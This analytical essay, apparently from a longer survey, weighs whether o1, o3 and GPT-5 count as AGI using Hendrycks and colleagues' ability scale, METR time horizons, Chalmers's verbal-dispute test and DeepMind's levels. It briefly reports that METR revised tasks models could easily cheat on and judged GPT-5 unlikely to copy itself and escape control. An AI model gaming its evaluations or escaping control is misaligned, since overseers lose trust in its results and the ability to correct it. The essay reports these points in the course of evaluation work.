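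As evidence for the measure, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence because the percentage of puzzles a model solves is a different quantity from the percentage of human abilities it has, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have matched a different number.

Fourati also applies geometric means within each ability. Hearing then drops from 60% to nearly zero because GPT-5 got no points for speech sounds, rhythm or music. This seems to push the method too far. A zero on a one-point subtest often means only that the model missed the pass mark, as GPT-5 did in visual reasoning, but multiplication treats the ability as completely absent. The zero for memory storage is more meaningful, since GPT-5 failed every subtest in that category.

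Whether addition or a stricter rule is better depends on what the score is for. The brilliant person in the earlier example who forms no new memories would get 90% by addition, assuming full marks elsewhere, and about 38% on Fourati's measure. The 90% is a reasonable measure of how much of the human range this person has, but the 38% better indicates how they would cope with a job that uses all ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not trying to predict job automation, which is some justification for adding.

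### Memory, notes and search

Graders test memory storage by giving the model information in one session and checking whether it remembers it in a new one, without external tools. A grader might teach the model a made-up cipher, give it 48 hours' worth of other experiences and then ask it to encrypt a message. Or the grader might tell it to sign emails to a partner with "Love" and check a week later whether it still does so without a reminder. GPT-5 scored zero on all three kinds of memory that Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish: linking items together, remembering the gist of events, and recalling things word for word.

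People can work around language models' weak long-term memory by putting a long history into the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, or by having software search a database and add the relevant passages. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions", which use a strength to make up for a weakness. They think that long contexts use working memory in place of storage, which takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Search makes up for the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training and its lack of a growing memory of its own experiences. They suggest that a real solution might be a component that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it works.

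The opposing view is that a test should rate the whole system people use. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* agrees that current systems aren't AGI but calls it debatable whether memory is what they lack, because ChatGPT already has a form of it. ChatGPT can save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. With this feature turned on, GPT-5 could presumably remember how to sign an email. The rules for the memory tests give internet search as an example of an external tool, but don't specify whether a product's own saved notes count as one.

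*a bad definition of agi* (2025), a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, asks why chain of thought isn't also a contortion, since it uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its automatic mode, in which the router can choose the reasoning model, so chains of thought probably contributed to its score. The critique also imagines an AI made of four parts that are stupid separately but think like a person together. Switching off one part would make the AI fail, even if the complete system deserved to be called AGI.

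This is a strong objection, because Hendrycks and colleagues don't give a general rule for what belongs to the model and what is an aid. The rule can't be based on how much computation something takes, since chains of thought take a lot too. They are also not entirely consistent, since they allow search for questions about current affairs, which a model with fixed parameters couldn't otherwise answer.

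One argument for this scoring is that psychologists don't let people take notes during a memory test, and looking things up is different from learning. A person who reads a diary every morning may know what happened yesterday without getting any better at their job. Saved notes work well for a phone number or a preference, but they seem less likely to work for a skill that someone picks up over months and could not fully write down.

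But if the workarounds fail over weeks, graders could allow them instead of banning them, and test for something that takes weeks to learn. Many of the suggested tasks are much easier, such as recalling a limerick, a list of 10 to 20 words or the plot of a 3,000-word story. A system with good notes would probably do better than most people on these tasks, and it would fail only because of the ban. It would be fairer to report two scores, one for the model alone and one for the model with its usual tools. Such scores can be far apart. GPT-6 Astra has two results on ARC-AGI-3, and it got the much higher one with a setup that, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, improved its memory.

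The dispute could raise GPT-5's total by at most 14 points. Full marks for memory storage would add 10 points, and GPT-5 would gain another four if search eliminated false answers. Its score would then be 71%, still well short of AGI on this scale. The dispute matters much more under stricter rules like Fourati's.

### A human theory applied to machines

The evidence for Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from differences between people. Researchers group two skills under the same ability because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. This may not be true of language models, which learn differently. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech in noisy recordings and none for telling whether nonsense words rhyme, although the theory treats both as parts of hearing.

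Aguilera Briones also argues that standardization ensures testers follow the same procedure, but doesn't show that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. Exam grades, including o1's, have this problem because a model can memorize far more than a student. Asking graders to check for memorization helps, but it relies on their judgment. Aguilera Briones adds that the theory's independent origin is no reason to trust the weights and adapted tests, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose those themselves.

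The scale is still useful even if the ten abilities don't form natural groups in a model, because they are a fairly comprehensive list of what people can do. A definition of human-level AI needs such a list, and Kazemi's "most tasks" didn't have one. But the theory can't justify treating each ability as an equal share of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they write that other weights could be reasonable too.

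Changing the weights would not change GPT-5's total much. Doubling the weight of any single ability gives a total between 52% (for memory storage) and 61% (for mathematics). Replacing addition with a stricter rule for combining the scores has a much larger effect.

Hearing and speed are the least convincing parts of the list. A deaf adult would lose the 10 points for hearing and two for remembering sounds, and so could get at most 88%, but nobody would say that a deaf adult lacks general intelligence. It is also strange to award three points for a natural-sounding voice if the aim is to exclude the quality of a system's sensors and limbs. Setting the threshold for AGI at 100% makes it harder for Hendrycks and colleagues to reply that they are describing a typical human range, which no individual has to match completely.

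The speed tests count time spent on a chain of thought against the model, so the method that improves a model's reasoning can lower its speed score. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 sometimes reasons at length about simple tasks. It is much faster than people at reading, writing and arithmetic, but each is worth only one point. Without hearing and speed, GPT-5 would have 48 of 80 points, or 60%, so those two categories don't explain why its total is so far below 100%.

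Another limitation, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, is that the examples are in English and some are specific to American culture. Reynolds adds that graders test each system only once. A single test can't show whether an ability is stable, because a model might pass one day and fail a reworded version the next.

### Other models and the forecast

The scale has had little use since its publication. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it can't show how much of the 30-point improvement had happened by the time people were arguing about o1 and o3.

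Khoja and Hiscott interpret 57% as about halfway to AGI, which isn't a good description because, by their own account, some points are harder to gain than others. They expect ordinary engineering to fix most of the gaps in vision, hearing, speed, working memory and false answers. For memory storage, they think developers need a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models.

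Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. Because memory storage is worth 10 points, no model can score above 95% without earning more than half of them, so the forecast depends on either solving continual learning or changing the rule about tools.

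## How long a task o1, o3 and GPT-5 can complete

METR's time horizons are more directly relevant than GPT-5's 57% to how much work a model can take over, because they compare models with professionals doing technical tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), partly because models were reaching the top of successive benchmarks, making old and new models hard to compare. They put o1's horizon at 39 minutes.

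### From timed experts to a number of minutes

The original set had 170 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours of human work. The paper gives these examples:

| Time for a skilled person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
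| 8 hours | Rewrite part of a program that tests trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

METR gets from tasks like these to a horizon in five steps:

1. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. (For one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.)
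2. It connects a model to tools, so that it can run code and act on the results, and has it attempt each task several times. The 2025 paper used about eight attempts.
3. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task has a sliding score, the pass mark represents human performance.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

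The human times are rough. Kwa and colleagues had no successful human attempt for 21 of the tasks, so researchers estimated how long those would take a person. Even a time measured from one person has about a one in five chance of being off by a factor of more than three, according to METR's later analysis of the noise.

People also failed often, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts on the two task sets that contain nearly all the longer tasks. METR leaves the failures out of its time estimates because many had little to do with how long the task takes. If it had treated a failed three-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than three hours, its estimates would have been longer, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the measure's limitations. The models' horizons would then presumably have been longer too.

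The curve in step four is a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly 0% for very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

*p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 1/2. Each time the task doubles in length, the odds of failure grow by a factor of 2^β, so a model with a large *β* goes quickly from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make each model's actual successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so four similar tasks count as much as two unrelated ones.

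Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any level of reliability:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50%, the part in brackets is 1 and the answer is just *h*.

### The estimates and their revisions

METR published its first figures for o3 and GPT-5 when OpenAI released the models, and revised them in January 2026. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | First estimate (minutes) | January 2026 estimate (minutes) |
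|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 [48, 165] | 121 [74, 201] |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68, 281] | 214 [117, 480] |

To get the intervals, METR repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamples of its tasks and attempts. The intervals for o3 and GPT-5 overlap a lot, but the ranking of the two models is more certain than the overlap suggests. Most of the error comes from which tasks are in the set, and a set that is too easy or too hard shifts both models' estimates in the same direction. METR is therefore more confident about comparisons between models, and about the trend over several years, than about any single model's number.

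The two estimates for GPT-5 differ mainly because METR changed the set of tasks, not because the model improved. The set grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed the definition or the human time of another 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

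METR also moved to different testing software at the same time. For o3 the effects can be separated, at least roughly. On the old tasks, the new software lowered its horizon from 94 to 78 minutes. With the new tasks and the new software, the horizon was about 120. So the change of tasks more than accounts for the rise. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which means that the two columns don't measure exactly the same thing. (A revised version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues has yet another figure for o3, 110 minutes.)

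In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. A penalty on large values of *β* had made every curve too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20%, it would be about 171 minutes, still well inside the January interval.

The choice of tasks matters more than such corrections. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had just 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that matters most for o3 and GPT-5. It adds that most of those over two hours came from cybersecurity contests, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. This is a reasonable worry about any one model's figure, but a weaker objection to the overall trend, which covers tasks from seconds to many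 hours.

### Shorter horizons at higher reliability

Success half the time is a low standard for many jobs. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for GPT-5 was originally about 25 minutes, compared with 137 minutes at 50% (METR's figure before rounding differences turned it into 138). These two numbers are enough to work out the slope of the curve:

1. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, so 25 = 137 × 0.25^(1/β).
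2. This gives a *β* of about 0.8.
3. At 90%, 1/p − 1 is 1/9, and 137 × (1/9)^(1/β) is about 9 minutes.

| Reliability | GPT-5's horizon on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | About 9 minutes |
| 99% | About half a minute |

METR does not publish the last two rows. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, more than its entire set contains. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

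The curve's shape can also distort the horizons. Models occasionally fail tasks that take people a few seconds, and the logistic curve can only fit these failures by becoming shallower everywhere. This tends to make the 80% horizon too short and, for the strongest models, the 50% horizon too long. When METR tried other reasonable curves on recent models, some of the 80% horizons doubled, while the 50% horizons fell by up to 35%, so GPT-5's true 90% horizon could easily be longer than 9 minutes.

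Which row matters depends on the work. A model that succeeds half the time may be very useful if a user can quickly check the result and throw away a bad one, especially because attempts are cheap. Kwa and colleagues found that over 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth as much as a human expert would have. But according to METR, some tasks are only worth automating if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are expensive or hard to spot. GPT-5's two-hour figure, which assumes a 50% success rate, is nearly irrelevant to those tasks.

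### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they look up fewer things and often write a program in one go. GPT-5's horizon is therefore not comparable with the several days in Bloomberg's description of agents, the third of OpenAI's levels.

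METR also doesn't count a task as long just because it is repetitive. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried. GPT-5 can do some of this even though it has no lasting memory, because each task is self-contained.

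It would also be wrong to conclude that GPT-5 has an even chance at any two-hour task. METR looked at how it did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours:

- It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them.
- It failed every attempt at another third.
- It sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the rest.

If each attempt had been like a coin toss, GPT-5 would have solved only about 2% of the tasks on all six attempts and failed about 2% on all six. So the 50% success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks, and to a lesser extent luck. Someone who gets a bad answer from GPT-5 on a two-hour task may not get a better one by asking again.

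This also shows that human time is only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model. One task might take an expert two hours because it involves a lot of routine code, and another might take as long because it needs an unusual idea. There is no reason to expect a model to do equally well on both.

### From METR's tasks to other work

Horizons vary widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar calculation to nine existing benchmarks and found that the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to use a computer by looking at the screen or navigating web pages.

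Inaccurate mouse clicks may be part of the explanation, since 75% of failures on one computer-use benchmark were traced to them. But models also did badly on a benchmark where they could read web pages as text. These horizons are noisier than those from METR's own tasks, because many of the benchmarks have no data on how long humans take and METR had to estimate it.

It is doubtful that time horizons are a meaningful measure in some fields. Models were only slightly worse at answering questions about hour-long videos than about short ones. On a set of freelance programming jobs, o1's success had no significant relationship with how much the job paid. The second result is more surprising, because the jobs closely resemble METR's tasks and better-paid ones presumably take longer. METR has not found an explanation.

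METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, even in software. They have complete instructions and a clear way to check the result. None of the original tasks required working with other people, and a single mistake had serious consequences in very few of them. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they had been improving about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half.

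Kwa and colleagues examined a sample of 32 failed runs by o1 and found that it had abandoned the task too early in half of them. It had kept repeating a failed action in only two, compared with 12 of 31 failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-4. o1 was apparently better at detecting when an action wasn't working, but it didn't always try a different one.

Another difference is that people already know a lot about their own jobs. METR had outside contractors fix five real problems in its own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The success rates of o1 and two other models fit the contractors' times much better than the staff's. If the ratio between contractors' and staff's times held generally, a 137-minute task would take someone familiar with the code only 8 to 27 minutes. Five problems are too few to rely on, but it makes sense that people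 who know the code would be faster, and METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

The automatic scoring is probably the most serious limitation. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a test in which reviewers judged whether a project could accept a model's code without substantial extra work, checking for problems such as missing functions, inadequate tests, poor documentation and bad formatting. The test covered only 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and the code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed the review (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). In a larger METR study from March 2026, with 296 pieces of AI-written code, maintainers would also have rejected many that had passed the tests (Baker, *Passing tests are not enough*, 2026).

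These results suggest that a horizon overstates how much finished work a model can deliver. They don't make METR's comparison with people unfair, because the professionals who set the task lengths only had to reach the same score, and they might also have needed longer to write code that a maintainer would accept. The same progress report includes a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, even though they thought the tools were speeding them up. The trial used tools from early 2025, before GPT-5, and the developers were working on code they knew well, where contractor-level help is probably least useful.

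### From minutes to a verdict on AGI

METR uses time horizons to judge specific dangers and doesn't say how many minutes would make a model AGI. After evaluating GPT-5, it concluded that small further improvements to similar models were unlikely to pose risks from automating AI research or from a model copying itself and escaping control. To call GPT-5 "far from AGI" or "near AGI", a reader has to add a threshold, a level of reliability and an assumption about work outside software, and decide whether "near" refers to GPT-5's ability or to how soon a later model will reach AGI.

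Kwa and colleagues discuss an infinite time horizon as one possible threshold for AGI. If an AGI can do every task that experts can, with at least a 50% chance of success, then its success rate doesn't fall below 50% at any task length. By this standard, no model with a finite horizon is AGI, including GPT-5, and GPT-5's two-hour horizon can't be expressed as a meaningful fraction of the threshold. An infinite horizon in software alone wouldn't be enough either, since a system could have one and still be useless at everything else.

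A more practical threshold is a month of work, or 167 hours. The researcher Richard Ngo defined a "one-month AGI" as a system that beats most knowledgeable people at tasks they have a month to do, and thought such a system would be better than people at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes is about 2% of a working month, so it would have to double five and a half times to reach the threshold. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, that would happen in late 2028, and at the faster pace METR has measured since 2023, around August 2027. Kwa and colleagues say their own forecasts are for a one-month horizon on software tasks, not for Ngo's one-month AGI, which would have to do well in other fields too.

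Some readers have drawn bolder conclusions. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold per year and, though it expects growth to slow, infers that AGI may be around three years away. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing a model's reliability with that of the people METR hired, instead of with a fixed 50%. Because those people often failed at long tasks, a model can match them on such tasks without being very reliable. The post estimates that models will reach human level on tasks of all lengths around 2026 or 2027.

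Holding people and models to the same standard is a good idea, but METR's data are not well suited to it. METR encouraged people to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, so their failures are weak evidence of what they could have done with more time or a stronger incentive. Comparing models with these people's success rates will therefore make the models look closer to human level than they are.

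Extrapolation also becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes. There is a good argument that growth must eventually speed up if AGI has an infinite time horizon, meaning it can complete tasks of any length, but nobody knows by how much. METR notes that in one prominent forecasting model, changing the assumption about this speed-up can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

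So far, horizons have kept growing quickly. In September 2026, Claude Mythos Preview still had the longest on METR's list, probably 16 hours or more. METR can't be more precise because none of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and in January it had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours.

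## Where the verdicts conflict and where they answer different questions

Readers have to decide what "AGI" means before they can judge from GPT-5's two-hour time horizon whether the model qualifies. Everyone who applied the term to o1 and o3 had to do the same, often without saying so, so some of their disagreements may be more about the word than about the models. *Verbal Disputes*, a 2011 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes a way to test whether a disagreement is about a word.

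### Banning the word "AGI"

Chalmers begins with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk always stays between them. The man goes around the squirrel if that means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so they can only disagree about what "go around" means.

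Most disputes are harder to diagnose, because people often can't say exactly what they mean by a word. Chalmers's method works without definitions:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about. Settling it, either way, should settle the original dispute too.
3. If there is such a sentence, the two sides have a real disagreement and can argue about that instead. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

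The method can fail for very basic words. If a language has only one moral term, people who ban it may have no way to state a moral disagreement. "AGI" isn't that basic, since people often explain it in other words.

Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it, so the dispute over "o3 is AGI" has to be tested separately for each pair of opponents. Cowen accepted the sentence and Marcus rejected it, but their dispute is what Chalmers calls partly verbal. Without the word "AGI", Cowen's claim is that o3 outperforms people on a vast range of topics, and Marcus's is that it makes things up and fails at things people find easy. Both claims can be true, and Cowen had conceded that o3 makes mistakes. They may still disagree about how well o3 copes with problems unlike its training data. If it copes as well as people do, Marcus loses his main explanation for its failures. If it copes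 badly, Cowen can still keep his verdict, because he based it on how smart o3 seems in conversation.

When people have stated their definitions, Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with two numbered ones. Here, AGI-1 could mean Kazemi's "better than most humans at most tasks", and AGI-2 could mean Chollet's system for which nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. o3-preview could be AGI-1 without being AGI-2, so calling it AGI by Kazemi's definition wouldn't contradict Chollet. Whether it beat most people at most tasks is a question of fact, but Chollet wasn't trying to answer it.

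The ban can also show when people agree only in their wording. Altman and Marcus both denied that an OpenAI model was AGI. If OpenAI had given GPT-5 the ability to keep learning and changed nothing else, it would have resolved Altman's main objection but not a complaint like Marcus's about made-up facts.

"o1 is a reasoner" and "o3 fails ARC-AGI-2" concern different models, and o1 could do well on exams while o3 did badly on puzzles. Whether the two claims conflict depends on the wording of OpenAI's second level. "Human-level problem-solving" is too vague to clearly conflict with a low puzzle score. Bloomberg's wording, however, requires a system to solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles seem to be basic problems, since they need no specialized knowledge and take people less than three minutes on average. A system at level two by that wording should therefore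 score far above 3%, but o1-pro scored under 1%. OpenAI could reply that "basic problems" doesn't include visual puzzles.

### Changing one part of a criterion

Changing the criterion can also reverse many of the verdicts, even without new evidence about the model. Each row below changes one part of the criterion and keeps the rest.

| Verdict | Part changed | Change | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
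| o1 has reached level two | Reference group | Compare o1 with research specialists | It hasn't |
| o1 is AGI (Kazemi) | Aggregation rule | Require nearly all common tasks, not most | Not AGI |
| o3-preview passes the 85% prize mark on ARC-AGI-1 | Resources allowed | 6 samples per puzzle, not 1,024 | It falls short |
| o3-preview is not AGI (Chollet) | Threshold | Allow failures on a few easy tasks | No longer ruled out |
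| Released o3 is AGI (Cowen) | Reliability demanded | Require it to make things up as rarely as a careful person | Not AGI |
| Released o3 is below the average online worker on ARC-AGI-1 | System version | Use o3-preview | Above |
| Released o3 fails ARC-AGI-2 | Reference group | Use any of the human baselines | Still fails |
| GPT-5 can do two-hour tasks (METR) | Reliability demanded | 80% success, not 50% | About 25 minutes |
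| GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI | Aggregation rule | Grade it by its weakest ability | 0% |

The ARC-AGI-2 result is the most robust, since it stays the same whichever group of people a judge picks as the comparison. GPT-5's score below 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues is also fairly robust to changes in the weights and the rule about tools. A judge could only call GPT-5 AGI on this scale by setting the threshold much lower.

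Two people can compare language models with the same kind of human and still reach different verdicts. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the common argument that language models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task performance could support that conclusion if the tasks are varied enough. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues also uses a well-educated adult, but it doesn't support the conclusion because it requires the adult's whole range of abilities. Chollet's approach doesn't support it either, and a definition based on replacing labor leaves the question open without evidence about jobs.

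Someone who thinks the models are AGI could reply that the strict definitions require too much, and that a system that already does most of an adult's paid work shouldn't also have to match the adult's memory. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but points out that it is an argument for choosing one definition over another and that people should make it openly. That seems right, and the choice needn't be arbitrary, since an employer has a good reason to care about memory that a student who wants help with an essay does not.

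### Agreement on the order of the models

The measures agree much more on which model is ahead. METR ranks GPT-5 above o3 and o3 above o1. Released o3 scored about twice as high as o1-pro on ARC-AGI-1, but both scored within the noise on ARC-AGI-2, so that test can't rank them. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only one of the three models, but they put it well above the older GPT-4.

This pattern extends to other models and tests. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The median was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks and 0.79 for pairs in the same category. It was still 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model that ranks high in one subject usually ranks high in others.

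However, this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks that the tests measure the same thing. Epoch AI warns that correlations will be higher for benchmarks with sparse data from a long period, such as METR's time horizons, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. OpenAI released o1, o3 and GPT-5 in that order within a year, so any test that tracks general progress would probably rank them the same way, even if it measured something quite different from the other tests.

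Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a common factor more directly, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then repeats the process on the variation that remains. The first sum gave the benchmarks fairly similar positive weights and captured about half the variance. This gives some support to a single scale like the one *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses for both model capability and benchmark difficulty. However, Epoch AI filled in missing scores using similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

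The next sum was only borderline significant but easy to interpret. It gave high scores to models that were good at acting as agents and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague recognized this as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and five versions of Claude had the highest scores. GPT-5 was at the opposite end. A judge who cares most about how well models act as agents would therefore rate GPT-5 lower, relative to Claude, than a judge who cares most about mathematics, though both would rate it above o1.

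Other researchers have disagreed about how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found a single general factor and another found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that cover too few abilities.

Even a strong common factor wouldn't show that the models were close to human level. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that such a factor describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities there are. For example, ten models could rank identically on every test and all lack long-term memory.

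The common order also doesn't hold once people are included. On graduate-level science questions, o1 scored higher than the experts OpenAI recruited, but on ARC-AGI-2 the average member of the public scored more than 60 points higher than the released o3. Because the order depends on the test, judges have to choose which scale to use as well as where on it to draw the line for AGI.

Agreeing on the order of the models also doesn't settle how far apart they are. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts AI capability with temperature, where each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat. No measure of AI capability has equal steps like that. Lewis considers Epoch AI's index similar to IQ, where the size of each step depends on assumptions in the statistical model, so the 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 needn't represent the same improvement as the next 30 would. Two people can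 therefore agree that GPT-5 is better than o3 and o3 better than o1, and still disagree about whether GPT-5 is most of the way to human level.

### Disagreements that survive the ban

Once "AGI" and its synonyms are gone, at least three questions of fact remain, and better evidence could in principle answer all of them.

**Did o3-preview adapt to new puzzles, or did it benefit from practice on similar ones?** The released o3's score suggests that practice doesn't fully explain o3-preview's result, but the most direct test would be to run a version of o3-preview that wasn't trained on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

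Epoch AI frames the question more generally. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives success at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

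A better test would use an unusual benchmark that no model had been trained for. This is hard to arrange because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. ARC-AGI-2 came fairly close to this in April 2025, and o3's result on it suggests that strong exam performance did not carry over to combining unfamiliar rules. But nearly every system scored close to zero, and a test that hard can't show much about which abilities tend to occur together.

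Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 without tools that might supply the memory it lacks. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would test the whole system with its built-in tools. They argue that companies often don't disclose how their systems work inside, that the parts may not be separable, and that results for a bare model reveal little about the product people use. They acknowledge that the same model would then seem more intelligent with better software around it, which is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

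Their list of ten abilities separates memory, the ability to store and retrieve information, from learning, the ability to gain knowledge or skills from experience. Testers could therefore credit saved notes toward memory and still check learning by comparing how fast GPT-5 with notes and a new employee get better at the same job. Both sides could accept the result whatever they think "the model" includes.

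**Do test results carry over to ordinary work?** Burnell and colleagues write that tests of separate abilities can help explain why a system fails, but can't replace trials on the work it will do, which better predict its economic effects. METR's reviews of AI-written code support this view. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post by Milan proposed a stricter trial, in which the system replaces a journalist, a paralegal or a research assistant and gets no more supervision than a person would. The commenter was certain that o3 was nowhere near passing, but cited no attempt to run the trial.

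### Placing the models on Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, in *Position*) is a useful test case because it separately rates two things that other scales tend to mix. One is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can do that well. Generality is rated only as narrow or general.

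| Level | Performance required | General systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| Exceptional (formerly "virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| Superhuman | Better than all people | None |

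A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on most non-physical tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. "Skilled adults" are people who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing would compare a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches many earlier definitions of AGI.

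It is easy enough to rate o1 on a single task. In OpenAI's simulated programming contests it reached the 89th percentile of competitors, which makes it Competent and one point short of Expert. A rating for o1, o3 or GPT-5 as a general system would need much more:

- a list of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help
- results on each task from adults who have the relevant skill
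- the share of tasks a system has to pass, which Morris and colleagues expect to be very high but below 100%
- a decision about whether some tasks are compulsory
- a rule about tools, which they leave open

GPT-5's rating could depend on which tasks are compulsory. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality. If a system must retain what it learns, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would presumably keep it at the Emerging level, however well it did elsewhere. If picking up a skill within one conversation is enough, GPT-5 would have a better chance of a higher rating.

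Their tests for whether a system has reached a level can also conflict. They say a system must pass a very high share of the benchmark to reach a level, but that finding tasks people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show it hasn't. A model that passes 95% of the tasks and fails a few that almost everyone finds easy would seem to meet both conditions, so o3-preview's admirers and critics could each cite this paper in their favor.

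Morris and colleagues have not rated o1, o3 or GPT-5 on their scale of AGI levels. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging, judging them Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at mathematics or getting facts right. A revision from September 2025, seven weeks after GPT-5 came out, still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved", but the surrounding text still describes the systems of 2023, so this is not a verdict on GPT-5. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses the same scale and also rates systems from about 2024 as Emerging. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) equates AGI with the Competent level and describes the models of 2026 as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough".

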